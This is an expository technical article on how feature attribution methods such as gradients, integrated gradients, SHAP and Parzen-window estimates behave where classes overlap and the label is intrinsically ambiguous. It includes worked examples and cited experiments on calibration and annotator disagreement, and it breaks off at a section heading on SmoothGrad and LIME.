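# Feature attribution where classes overlap and the label is ambiguous

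## What is an intrinsically ambiguous label, and what does a feature attribution measure?

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. They assign each feature of an input (such as a pixel, a word or a patient's blood pressure) a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. With a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, people mostly use these numbers to find out why the model put an input in one class rather than another.

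Some inputs give no reason to prefer one label over another. For example, if writers produce a particular handwritten stroke equally often for a 1 and a 7, even a perfect classifier can only guess which digit was meant. An attribution method will still return a number for every feature. The meaning of these numbers depends on the kind of ambiguity and on what the method compares the input with, so both need exact definitions.

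### The posterior and the best possible classifier

Call the two classes 1 and 0. The posterior at an input x is the true probability of class 1 given that input, p(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x), where X stands for a random input and Y for its label. It is a fact about the population that the data come from, and a model's estimate of it may be wrong. Suppose class 1 makes up a share π₁ of the population and class 0 the remaining share π₀. Let q₁(x) and q₀(x) be the densities of the two classes, that is, how thickly the inputs of each class lie around x. Bayes' rule then gives

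p(x) = π₁q₁(x) / [π₁q₁(x) + π₀q₀(x)].

Where neither class has any inputs, the posterior is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine it. This matters because some attribution methods evaluate the model at such points.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) starts its theory of explanation from the Bayes classifier, which picks the class with the smaller probability of error for each x. That probability is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), and no classifier with the same features can have a lower error probability. At p(x) = 1/2, either answer is wrong half the time, so the choice is arbitrary.

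Many classifiers do not compute a probability directly. They first compute a score on the scale of the log-odds, also called the margin,

m(x) = log[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = log(π₁/π₀) + log[q₁(x)/q₀(x)],

and then convert it with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The log-odds are zero where the posterior is one half, positive where class 1 is likelier, and they grow without limit as the posterior approaches 1. To get a label one only needs the sign of the score, which is how Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set up classification. Whatever a trained model actually computes, on either scale, is its fitted function f(x). It may come close to p(x) or m(x), or it may not.

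### Ambiguity that more data does not remove

An intrinsically ambiguous label remains uncertain even to someone who knows the posterior exactly. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, while uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, however well they know the coin. A person who doesn't know Swahili is just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary.

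The same output can come from either kind of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner who knows that a coin is fair with one who considers every possible bias equally likely. Both predict heads with probability one half. So a classifier's output of 0.5 doesn't prove that the posterior is one half, because the model may have been trained on too little data.

Suppose the posterior at some input really is one half and one could collect labels for that very input again and again. With 100 labels the observed share of class 1 would have a standard error of 0.05, and with 10,000 labels 0.005. The estimate of the posterior keeps improving while the next label stays as unpredictable as before. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make the same point about training: where the label has non-zero entropy given the input, an infinite amount of data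 only brings mixed labels. (Entropy measures the unpredictability of a random outcome. For two classes it peaks at one bit, when the posterior is one half.)

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that researchers use the two terms in different ways. Much of the literature defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample. All training inputs are at X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At X = 1, every label equals a hidden bit that is independent of the labels at X = 0. More samples from X = 0 therefore don't help predict the label at X = 1, but a single sample at X = 1 reveals it. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to the data one can collect. This is why the definition above refers to the posterior and not to the size of the dataset.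 By that definition, only the labels at X = 0 are intrinsically ambiguous, since the label at X = 1 is fixed but unknown.

Whether a label is intrinsically ambiguous also depends on which features are recorded. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, points out that measuring something more about each input can reduce the aleatoric part. Conversely, removing a feature can increase it. Suppose inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and belong to two equally frequent classes. Class 1 is uniform over the rectangle where x₁ runs from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 2, and class 0 is uniform over the rectangle where x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1. With x₂, the inputs can be classified without error, since class 1 lies above the line x₂ = 1 and class 0 below it. If x₂ is deleted from the records, the classes overlap where x₁ is between 1 and 2. Both have density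 1/2 there, so the posterior is exactly one half. Half of all inputs are now ambiguous, and the lowest achievable error rate has risen from zero to one quarter.

In real data, features go missing in less tidy ways. Mucsányi and colleagues give the examples of a partly covered two-digit number that could equally plausibly be 41 or 11, and photographs so small that human annotators disagree about whether they show a ship. Hüllermeier and Waegeman caution that adding a feature lowers the aleatoric uncertainty but makes the model harder to fit, so some of the uncertainty may return as epistemic uncertainty until there is more data.

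### Flat overlaps and crossings

In the example with the deleted feature, the posterior equals one half everywhere from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2, so moving an input slightly within that interval doesn't change its class probabilities. Such a region is a flat overlap. The other way for a posterior to reach one half is to pass through it while changing from favoring one class to favoring the other, and the surface where this happens is a crossing.

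The standard case of a crossing has one feature and two equally frequent classes, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density of variance 1, class 1 around +1 and class 0 around −1. The normalising constants cancel in the ratio of the densities, so the log-odds are

m(x) = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x,

and the posterior is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). It equals one half at x = 0 and nowhere else. At x = 0.1 it is already 0.55, at x = 0.5 it is 0.73, and at x = 1 it is 0.88. The two bell curves overlap over the whole line, in the sense that both densities are positive everywhere, but as Mucsányi and colleagues remark of overlapping Gaussians, the uncertainty is considerable only where the overlap is large. An input drawn from this population has probability zero of landing exactly on the crossing, and about one input in twenty has a posterior between 0.45 and 0.55. With more features the crossing becomes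 a curve or a surface, still with no thickness.

The class probability is 0.5 in both situations, but they differ in how a small change in the input affects that probability. At the crossing, increasing the feature slightly makes class 1 more likely and decreasing it slightly makes class 0 more likely, so the feature's effect has a direction. Inside a flat overlap, a small change in the feature makes neither class more likely.

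### Two running examples

The regions around flat overlaps can differ greatly, as two shapes show. In both, there are two features, the classes are equally frequent, and each class is uniformly distributed over its region. The notation [0,4]×[0,1] means that x₁ lies between 0 and 4 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

In the first example, the corner bars, class 1 fills the horizontal bar [0,4]×[0,1] and class 0 fills the vertical bar [0,1]×[0,4]. The bars overlap in the unit square [0,1]×[0,1]. In the second example, the offset squares, class 1 fills [0,2]×[0,2] and class 0 fills [1,3]×[1,3]. The squares overlap in the unit square [1,2]×[1,2].

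All four regions have area 4, so each class has density 1/4 wherever it is present. In either overlap Bayes' rule therefore gives

p(x) = (1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/4) = 1/2.

A quarter of the inputs in each class fall in the overlap. The Bayes classifier is right half the time there and always right elsewhere, so its error rate is one eighth in both examples.

The posterior is constant in the overlap because both class densities are uniform, which makes their ratio constant. It equals one half only because the two areas are equal and the two classes are equally frequent. For areas A₁ and A₀ and class frequencies π₁ and π₀, the posterior is (π₁/A₁) / (π₁/A₁ + π₀/A₀). If class 1 were twice as frequent as class 0, the posterior in the overlap would be 2/3. It would also be 2/3 with equal frequencies if the vertical bar were twice as long, because that would halve the density of class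 0. In both cases the posterior stays constant across the overlap, with log-odds of log 2 (about 0.69) instead of zero.

What distinguishes the two examples is the data geometry: where the inputs of each class lie and how densely, including any lower-dimensional surface (manifold) that holds them. Starting inside the overlap and changing one feature until the input leaves it, one arrives in these places:

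| Change | Corner bars | Offset squares |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ | class 1 only | class 0 only |
| Raise x₂ | class 0 only | class 0 only |
| Lower x₁ | no data | class 1 only |
| Lower x₂ | no data | class 1 only |

In the corner bars the two features favor opposite classes, and in the offset squares they favor the same class. The posterior doesn't show this difference around an interior point of the overlap, because it is 1/2 in every direction in both examples. At the edges of the overlap, the posterior jumps from 1/2 to 1 or 0, and the log-odds jump from zero to plus or minus infinity. A typical classifier is continuous and has finite scores, so its fitted function must differ from the posterior somewhere near those edges.

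### Three ways to score the features

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main methods in one notation and conclude that every one of them rests on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or to change. Two such choices recur, the baseline and the output to explain. The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, with which the method compares the input being explained. The choice of output matters because the probability and the log-odds are different functions, so their attributions generally differ.

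The simplest score is the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ of the fitted function at the input, one for each feature i. Baehrens and colleagues define their explanation of a two-class prediction as the gradient of the model's probability for class 1. A positive entry means that a slight increase in the feature raises that probability. The gradient has no baseline and lacks completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. It measures sensitivity at a single point, and Günther and colleagues prove that we learn little from this if the function could be any differentiable function. By their definition, an explanation is informative if it narrows the plausible functions to a less complex set, and the gradient does this when we also know that the function's slopes and curvatures are small.

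Integrated gradients (IG) extend the comparison to a distant baseline x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method because a function can change a great deal between the baseline and the input and yet be flat at the input, where the plain gradient is zero. IG follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

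IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions are complete, meaning that they sum to f(x) − f(x′). The proof requires f to be continuous. Networks built from the usual components are continuous, but the exact posterior of the corner bars is not. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image. With two classes, the effect of that advice depends on whether the score is a probability or log-odds. A probability near zero means near-certainty of class 0, whereas log-odds near zero mean that the two classes are about equally likely at the baseline.

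SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the earnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members. Let v(S) be the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. A feature's score is the change in v when one learns that feature, averaged over all orders in which one could learn the features. For d features,

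φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. With two features there are only two orders, and the score of the first is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

The baseline is the average output E[f(X)], the best guess before one knows any feature. The scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], so completeness holds here too, where it is called local accuracy.

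The definition doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown features. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known ones, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Interventional SHAP draws them from their distribution in the whole population regardless of the known ones, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where R stands for the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent, and in the corner bars the features are dependent. For an input with x₁ = 2, conditional SHAP fills in values of x₂ between 0 and 1, because only class 1 extends that far to the right and its x₂ lies in that range. In the whole population, x₂ exceeds 1 with probability 3/8, so interventional SHAP evaluates the model that often at points like (2, 3), where neither class has any data and no posterior exists.

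Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is the right definition. In their example, a function returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data. Conditional SHAP gives credit to x₂ even though it has no effect on the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They recommended the interventional version for explaining a loan refusal, because the applicant wants to know what the bank's model does with the application. For a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, they preferred scores that spread credit over correlated features, as the conditional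 version does, because the biologist cares much more about the patients than about any particular model.

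## What does a trained classifier output where the classes overlap?

An attribution method works on the fitted function, so its scores where the classes overlap depend on what training produces there. Most classifiers that output a probability learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives class 1 the probability q, the loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

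### Why the loss favors one half

At an input with posterior p, the expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected loss is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the only minimum is at q = p. When the labels are evenly split, the expected loss is 0.693 nats at q = 0.5, 0.714 at q = 0.6 and 1.204 at q = 0.9. It is higher at 0.9 than at 0.5 because moving q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.105 when the label is 1, but raises it from 0.693 to 2.303 when the label is 0.

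*Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) calls a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between probability and label, is another, so models that minimise it have the same target.

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the classifier's log-odds score m is 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − p, where p is the true probability of the positive class. When p = 1/2, the slope is zero at m = 0, so the expected loss is lowest there. Near m = 0, the loss exceeds its minimum by only about m²/8. An output probability of 0.6, which is 0.41 in log-odds, raises the loss by 0.02 nats.

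All this assumes that the training labels are random draws from the posterior. Datasets often contain the majority vote of several annotators instead, which changes the target. If 60% of annotators would choose class 1 for an image, the majority of 51 annotators chooses class 1 with probability 0.93, so the loss is minimized at 0.93 instead of 0.6. At exactly one half, the majority of an odd number of independent votes is equally likely to be either class, so the target remains one half. Majority labels from 51 annotators therefore leave the target flat where the posterior is one half throughout the overlap, but make it about 5.7 times as steep where the posterior crosses one half.

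In an example from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used three clusters of points, one of which had labels split 70 to 30. They trained a small neural network on only the majority label, then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a model's scores by one constant fitted on held-out labels. Measured against majority labels, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points. But measured against labels drawn from the true distribution, it grew from 6.26 to 9.64 points, because the correction had made the network more confident.

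### What a finite sample and a limited model do

Inputs with several continuous features rarely repeat exactly, so a training set usually has only one label for each input. The loss on that input is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1. Training moves the output toward one half only when the model has to give similar outputs to neighbouring inputs with different labels.

A decision tree uses thresholds on single features to divide the input space into boxes, called leaves, and outputs the share of class 1 among the training points in each leaf. If the true probability of class 1 is one half throughout a leaf with n points, that share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.1 for 25 points. Near one half, a change in probability corresponds to a change about four times as large in log-odds, so the leaf with 25 points has a typical error of about 0.4 in log-odds.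 These figures hold for leaves fixed in advance. But the training algorithm chooses thresholds by how well they separate the same labels it then averages, so the shares vary by more than 0.5/√n.

Larger leaves reduce the sampling error but may group inputs with different posteriors. Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate the trade-off with a handful of inputs on a line, whose posteriors generally fall from left to right. The expected Brier score is 0.5 for a tree with one leaf, 0.38 for a tree with one split, and 0.75 for a tree split until every leaf contains a single class. Within a flat overlap, all inputs share one posterior, so there is no trade-off and splitting can only add noise. But the tree has no access to the posterior, and the splitting rule cannot distinguish a chance imbalance in the labels from a real one.

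A model may also be unable to output a constant probability across an overlap. In the first section's example, deleting x₂ from the records left class 1 uniform from 0 to 2 and class 0 uniform from 1 to 3. Logistic regression makes the log-odds a straight line in the feature. Even with unlimited data, the line with the lowest cross-entropy crosses zero at 1.5 and falls by about 2.9 per unit. The fitted probability therefore drops from 0.81 at the left edge of the overlap to 0.19 at the right edge, so the model shows a crossing where the posterior is flat at 0.5.

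A classifier can also make the opposite error and output one half where the posterior is something else. In *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, Olson and Wyner (2018) drew 1,000 points with 50 features and set the posterior to 0.3 where the first feature was negative and to 0.7 elsewhere, so the other 49 features were irrelevant. They fitted random forests, which average many trees grown on random variations of the data. When each split could choose among 30 randomly picked features, the estimates centred on 0.3 and 0.7. When each split had to use a single randomly picked feature, the estimates shifted toward 0.5, because the leaves mixed points from both sides. Both forests reached the lowest possible error rate, 0.3, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference.

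### Memorising the labels or averaging them out

Flexible models can avoid the averaging. A tree grown until every leaf is pure outputs only 0s and 1s, and so does the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. If each class has probability one half throughout the overlap, these outputs reproduce the random labels of the training sample, and a fresh sample would give a different pattern. The expected Brier score there is 1, twice that of a constant output of one half, and the expected cross-entropy is infinite.

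Averaging many such trees helps, but only partly. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) examines 400 points whose labels are pure noise, with a posterior of 0.8 everywhere. Each tree confines the influence of a minority point to thin strips. The strips lie in different places from tree to tree, so a majority vote removes most of them and returns the more likely class nearly everywhere. When the posterior is 0.5, neither class is more likely, and the share of trees voting for class 1 varies around 0.5.

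Where the classes overlap, a random forest's predicted probabilities at its own training points are far from the posterior. Each tree is usually trained on a random resample of the data, which contains any given point with probability 0.63. If the trees are fully grown, the 63% trained on a point predict that point's own label. The remaining 37% predict a neighbour's label, which matches half the time if the posterior is 0.5. The forest therefore gives a training point's own label a probability of about 0.632 + 0.184 = 0.82 on average, instead of 0.5.

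*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (2024) found such peaks in clinical data. In maps of the estimated risk of several kinds of ovarian tumor, a random forest's probabilities rose sharply around individual patients in the training set, while a regression model's changed smoothly. On a measure of how well a model tells five kinds of tumor apart, where guessing scores 0.2, the forest scored 0.97 on its training data and 0.56 on new patients. The regression scored 0.52 on both, so the forest did slightly better on new patients even though it had memorised a great deal of its training data. Based on simulations of 192 scenarios, the study advises against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities.

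Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. With balanced classes it starts from log-odds of zero, which is correct where the classes overlap evenly. Suppose a new tree isolates 25 points there, 15 of them from class 1. In a common version of the method, the step is the excess of class 1 (15 − 12.5 = 2.5) divided by the sum of 25 × 0.25 and a penalty. With a penalty of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds of these points rise to 0.03 and their probability to 0.509. If later trees keep isolating the same points, the log-odds still climb toward log(15/10) = 0.41. The penalty and the learning rate therefore keep the output flat only if training ends early or the trees are too shallow to isolate such groups.

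Neural networks behave in a similar way. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than one lowers the loss further, so continued training produces very confident outputs even if many of the labels were due to chance. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), which proposes an attribution method, reports a clear example. It trained networks with four hidden layers for 200 passes over the data, without any of the usual safeguards against memorisation. The labels, from three classes, came from known scores with added noise, and the networks fitted every training label. On new data they were right 92%, 85% and 84% of the time in three tasks. Their mean confidence was about 0.98 in each task, and about 0.94 even when they were wrong. Katakam attributes the errors in the two harder tasks to label noise that no model could overcome, but memorising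 noisy labels can itself reduce accuracy, so some of those errors may have been avoidable. The noise in these tasks matters mainly near class boundaries, so the results are evidence about crossings and not about flat overlaps.

### Measured outputs on ambiguous images and sentences

With real data nobody knows the posterior, so researchers use the votes of many annotators as a substitute. These votes measure how people read an input, which is slightly different from the posterior. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that a digit its writer meant as a 7 is a 7 by intent, even if most observers see a 1.

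*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced Ambiguous-MNIST, an early attempt to manufacture ambiguity. Its images blend two handwritten digits by mixing their codes in a generative network, and each image carries several labels sampled from the output of existing classifiers. Training on these conflicting labels lowers a network's confidence, which *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) calls justified. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), the output probabilities of ordinary classifiers also separated deliberately ambiguous digits from clear ones well, but worked less well for pictures of clothing. This separation only requires a network to be less confident on the ambiguous images, so its outputs can still be far from one half.

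Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to relabel samples of ordinary MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. Annotators answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits, and each image received about six annotations. On Ambiguous-MNIST, the most common human label differed from the original synthetic label for about a third of the images. They then trained small networks on either the majority label or soft labels, which give the full distribution of answers. Late in training, on blended digits that had divided the annotators, a network gave the labelled digit a mean probability of 0.73 if trained on majority labels and 0.61 if trained on soft labels.

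The researchers also measured how far the outputs were from the human distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. On contested test images from Ambiguous-MNIST, the divergence was 0.91 nats after training on majority labels and 0.48 after training on soft labels. On contested images from ordinary MNIST, it was 1.66 and 0.67, respectively. A considerable gap therefore remained even with soft labels. All these models were trained with early stopping, so early stopping alone did not make up for the information missing from the majority labels.

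Results on ordinary photographs are similar. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes CIFAR-10H as 10,000 small images in ten classes, with more than 511,000 human judgments, 47 to 63 per image. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares these judgments with the outputs of eight networks trained on one label per image. For 50.4% of the images, all eight networks chose the same class even though the annotators disagreed. The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35.

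The 50.4% is less serious than it sounds, because one dissenting vote among fifty counts as disagreement. On the scale that Singh and Pakrashi use, the average disagreement was 0.075, roughly that of an image with two dissenters, while an even split between two classes scores 0.30. Their other dataset, FER+, is closer to the case of interest because its annotators disagreed more. It contains photographs of faces with up to ten votes each on the emotion shown, and its average disagreement was 0.247, about that of an eight-to-two vote. The correlations were higher there, between 0.41 and 0.55, but on a third of all images the networks were still unanimous when the annotators were not.

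Tao and colleagues measured the resulting overconfidence as the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of randomly drawn human labels that match its prediction. On CIFAR-10H, a standard image network had a gap of 5.0 percentage points. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another and often disagreed, the language model RoBERTa-Large had a gap of 27.8 points. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the gaps to 4.3 and 10.6 points, and scaling on the full distribution of votes reduced them to 1.5 and 3.2. Using a single randomly chosen vote per example worked about as well as using the full distribution, as expected from the loss argument, because random votes have the same expected loss as the distribution they come from. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) also corrects models on CIFAR-10H using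 several labels per image, and finds that its estimates of intrinsic ambiguity improve with more labels.

These experiments suggest that the usual training on one label per image leaves outputs too extreme where people disagree, and that better labels bring the outputs closer to the distribution of human labels. None of the experiments isolates inputs with a posterior of exactly one half.

### A small error in value, a large error in slope

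All the measurements so far concern the value of the output. Gradients, and the attribution methods built on them, use its slope, and a good value does not guarantee a good slope. Suppose the posterior is one half throughout some interval and the fitted function there is

f(x) = 0.5 + ε sin(x/ε²)

for some small number ε. Its value is never wrong by more than ε. Its slope is cos(x/ε²)/ε, which reaches 1/ε where it should be zero. With ε = 0.01, the output stays between 0.49 and 0.51 while the slope swings between −100 and 100. Making ε smaller improves the value and worsens the slope.

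Such a ripple barely increases the loss. For ε = 0.01, the expected loss exceeds its minimum of 0.693 nats by about ε², or 0.0001. With fewer than about 20,000 test inputs from the overlap, this excess is smaller than its own standard error. The reverse error is also possible, since a constant output of 0.6 has exactly the right slope but the wrong value.

In a real model, sampling error has an effect similar to that of this artificial sine wave. If the unit square where the corner bars overlap contains N training points and is divided into cells of width h, each cell holds about Nh² points, so its class share has a typical error of 0.5/(h√N). Neighbouring cells differ by about 1.4 times that amount, so a smooth function through the cell averages needs slopes of about 0.7/(h²√N). With 400 points and cells of width 0.25, the typical error is 0.1 and the typical slope is 0.57 per unit. Noise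 in a flat overlap can therefore produce slopes as steep as a real crossing, such as that of the two Gaussians in the first section, whose posterior crosses one half with a slope of 0.5.

More data need not cure this. If the cells shrink as the data grow, with h = N^(−1/3), the value becomes more accurate and the slope less so:

| Points in the overlap | Cell width | Typical error of the value | Typical false slope |
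|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 7.1 |

Bounding the slope also requires a limit on how sharply the function bends. If the value is within ε of one half and the second derivative never exceeds K in absolute value, the slope is at most √(2εK) at any point with enough room on both sides. For ε = 0.01 and K = 1, the limit is 0.14, and it applies at points at least 0.14 from both ends of the interval. Günther and colleagues' condition for informative gradients is similar, in that it requires slopes and curvatures to be small. Calibration doesn't provide such a limit. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides the log-odds by a constant. With two classes, this leaves the direction of every gradient unchanged and divides the false and real slopes in the log-odds by the same factor.

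## What do gradients report at an evenly balanced point?

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Where the predicted probability is one half, the gradient can be larger than anywhere else if the probability is crossing from favoring one class to favoring the other, or exactly zero if the input lies in a region where the classes overlap evenly and the probability stays constant.

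### Gradients of the probability and of the log-odds

The probability p is the logistic function of the log-odds m, and the logistic function has slope p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

∇p(x) = p(x)[1 − p(x)] ∇m(x).

The factor p(1 − p) equals 1/4 at p = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the example with two Gaussians, the log-odds m(x) = 2x have a slope of 2 everywhere, but the slope of the posterior falls from 0.5 at x = 0 to about 0.035 at x = 2, where the posterior is 0.98. In a flat overlap, m is constant, so both gradients are zero.

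These results correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they are easy to misread as measures of importance. At the point (1.5, 1.5) in the offset squares, each feature has a gradient of zero, even though the label is ambiguous only because both features lie between 1 and 2. A small probability gradient can also mean either that the classifier is nearly certain or that the input lies in a flat overlap. In the examples here, the slope of the log-odds distinguishes the two cases, since it is 2 for the Gaussians at x = 2 and zero in the overlap.

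Many networks compute one score per class, z₁ and z₀, and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes the log-odds are z₁ − z₀, so

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p)(∂z₁/∂x − ∂z₀/∂x).

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the identity for any number of classes and points out that adding the same function to every score changes each score's gradient but leaves all probabilities unchanged. In a flat overlap, the score gradients consist entirely of this shared part. If z₁ = z₀ = 5x₁, the probability is one half for every x₁, but the gradient of z₁ alone is 5. Another training run might produce z₁ = z₀ = 5x₂, which gives the same probabilities but assigns all the credit to x₂.

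For this reason, Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the gradient of the probability, except for methods that work poorly when gradients vanish near certainty. With two classes, the gradient of z₁ − z₀ avoids both problems, because the part shared by both logits cancels and no factor p(1 − p) shrinks the result. The choice of output often goes unstated. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods lack a clear distinction between logits and probabilities, and reports that the better choice for gradient methods varied considerably.

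The same identity applies to Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps and combines them into a heatmap. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's score heatmap and those of the other classes. For two evenly balanced classes, it is a quarter of the difference between the two score heatmaps. If both scores respond to the same regions in the same way, the difference is zero, even though either score heatmap alone might look like a sensible explanation.

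### What to do when the gradient is zero

Baehrens and colleagues already discussed vanishing gradients when they introduced gradients as explanations. For the Bayes classifier, they defined the explanation as the gradient of the probability that the label differs from the predicted class. This gradient changes sign at a crossing, although its length varies smoothly. In the Gaussian example, it is +0.5 just left of x = 0, where the classifier predicts class 0, and −0.5 just right of it, where the classifier predicts class 1. Their definition for trained two-class models avoids the sign change by always using the probability of class 1.

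Baehrens and colleagues give an example of a zero gradient with three clusters of points in a row, the middle one from a different class than its neighbours. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the gradient is zero. The second derivatives still show that the horizontal feature matters, but not which direction matters more, because moving either way leads to the other class. Baehrens and colleagues add that second derivatives don't help where the probability is flat, since they are also zero there.

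A wider Parzen window has been suggested for flat regions. A Parzen window estimates the probability of a class at x as that class's weighted share of the surrounding training points, where the weights fall off with distance as a Gaussian of width σ. Three widths were tested on a support vector machine, a classifier that outputs a decision without a probability. The width that best reproduced the machine's decisions gave gradients at the class borders and zeros inside the classes. A larger width also gave gradients inside the classes, pointing toward the other class. With a still larger width, the gradients pointed in only two directions, and some of them were wrong.

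This remedy has a further weakness in an even overlap. It uses the classifier's own labels for the points in the window, and a classifier may assign the whole overlap to either class without losing accuracy. Suppose it assigns the overlap of the corner bars to class 1. With unlimited data and σ = 0.5, the estimated gradient for class 1 at the centre of the overlap is (0.03, −0.26), which attributes the prediction almost entirely to x₂. If the classifier assigns the overlap to class 0 instead, the gradient is (0.26, −0.03), which attributes it almost entirely to x₁. With the true labels, the gradient would be (0.14, −0.14). Two classifiers that have the same error rate and differ only in how they break ties therefore get very different explanations.

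### How the answer depends on the width

The effect of the width is easiest to see with one feature. If we swap the classes in the earlier example with the deleted feature, class 0 is uniform on [0, 2] and class 1 on [1, 3]. The posterior for class 1 then jumps from 0 to one half at x = 1 and from one half to 1 at x = 2, so the gradient at x = 1.5 is zero.

A finite difference, [p(x + h) − p(x − h)] / 2h, can be used instead of a gradient. With h = 0.25, both points lie in the overlap and the result is 0. With h = 1, the points are 0.5 and 2.5, and the result is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. The result jumps to almost 1 as soon as h exceeds 0.5 and then falls as 1/(2h), so its size depends mostly on the chosen step.

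Averaging the posterior over Gaussian noise of width σ removes the jumps. The slope of the averaged posterior at 1.5 is φ(0.5/σ)/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The table compares it with the slope at the crossing of the two Gaussians after the same averaging. (Beyond the ends of the data, the calculation keeps the posterior at 0 on the left and 1 on the right.)

| Noise width σ | Slope in the flat overlap | Slope at the Gaussian crossing | Share of noise that leaves the overlap |
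|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000015 | 0.50 | under 0.0001% |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 62% |

At a width of 0.1, the slopes in the two situations differ by a factor of more than 30,000. At 0.5 they are nearly equal, with the flat overlap slightly steeper. The slope in the overlap is largest when the width equals the distance to the edges, also 0.5.

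A narrow window shows whether a slight change in the feature would make class 1 more likely at this input. A wide window shows whether class 1 is more common to the left or right of the input. The wide-window result can be useful, and it is correct in this example because class 1 lies to the right. But it describes the surroundings, out to a distance the analyst chose, rather than how the class probability behaves at the input itself. With several features, a single width also treats one unit of each feature as the same distance, so measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres changes the result.

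### SmoothGrad and LIME

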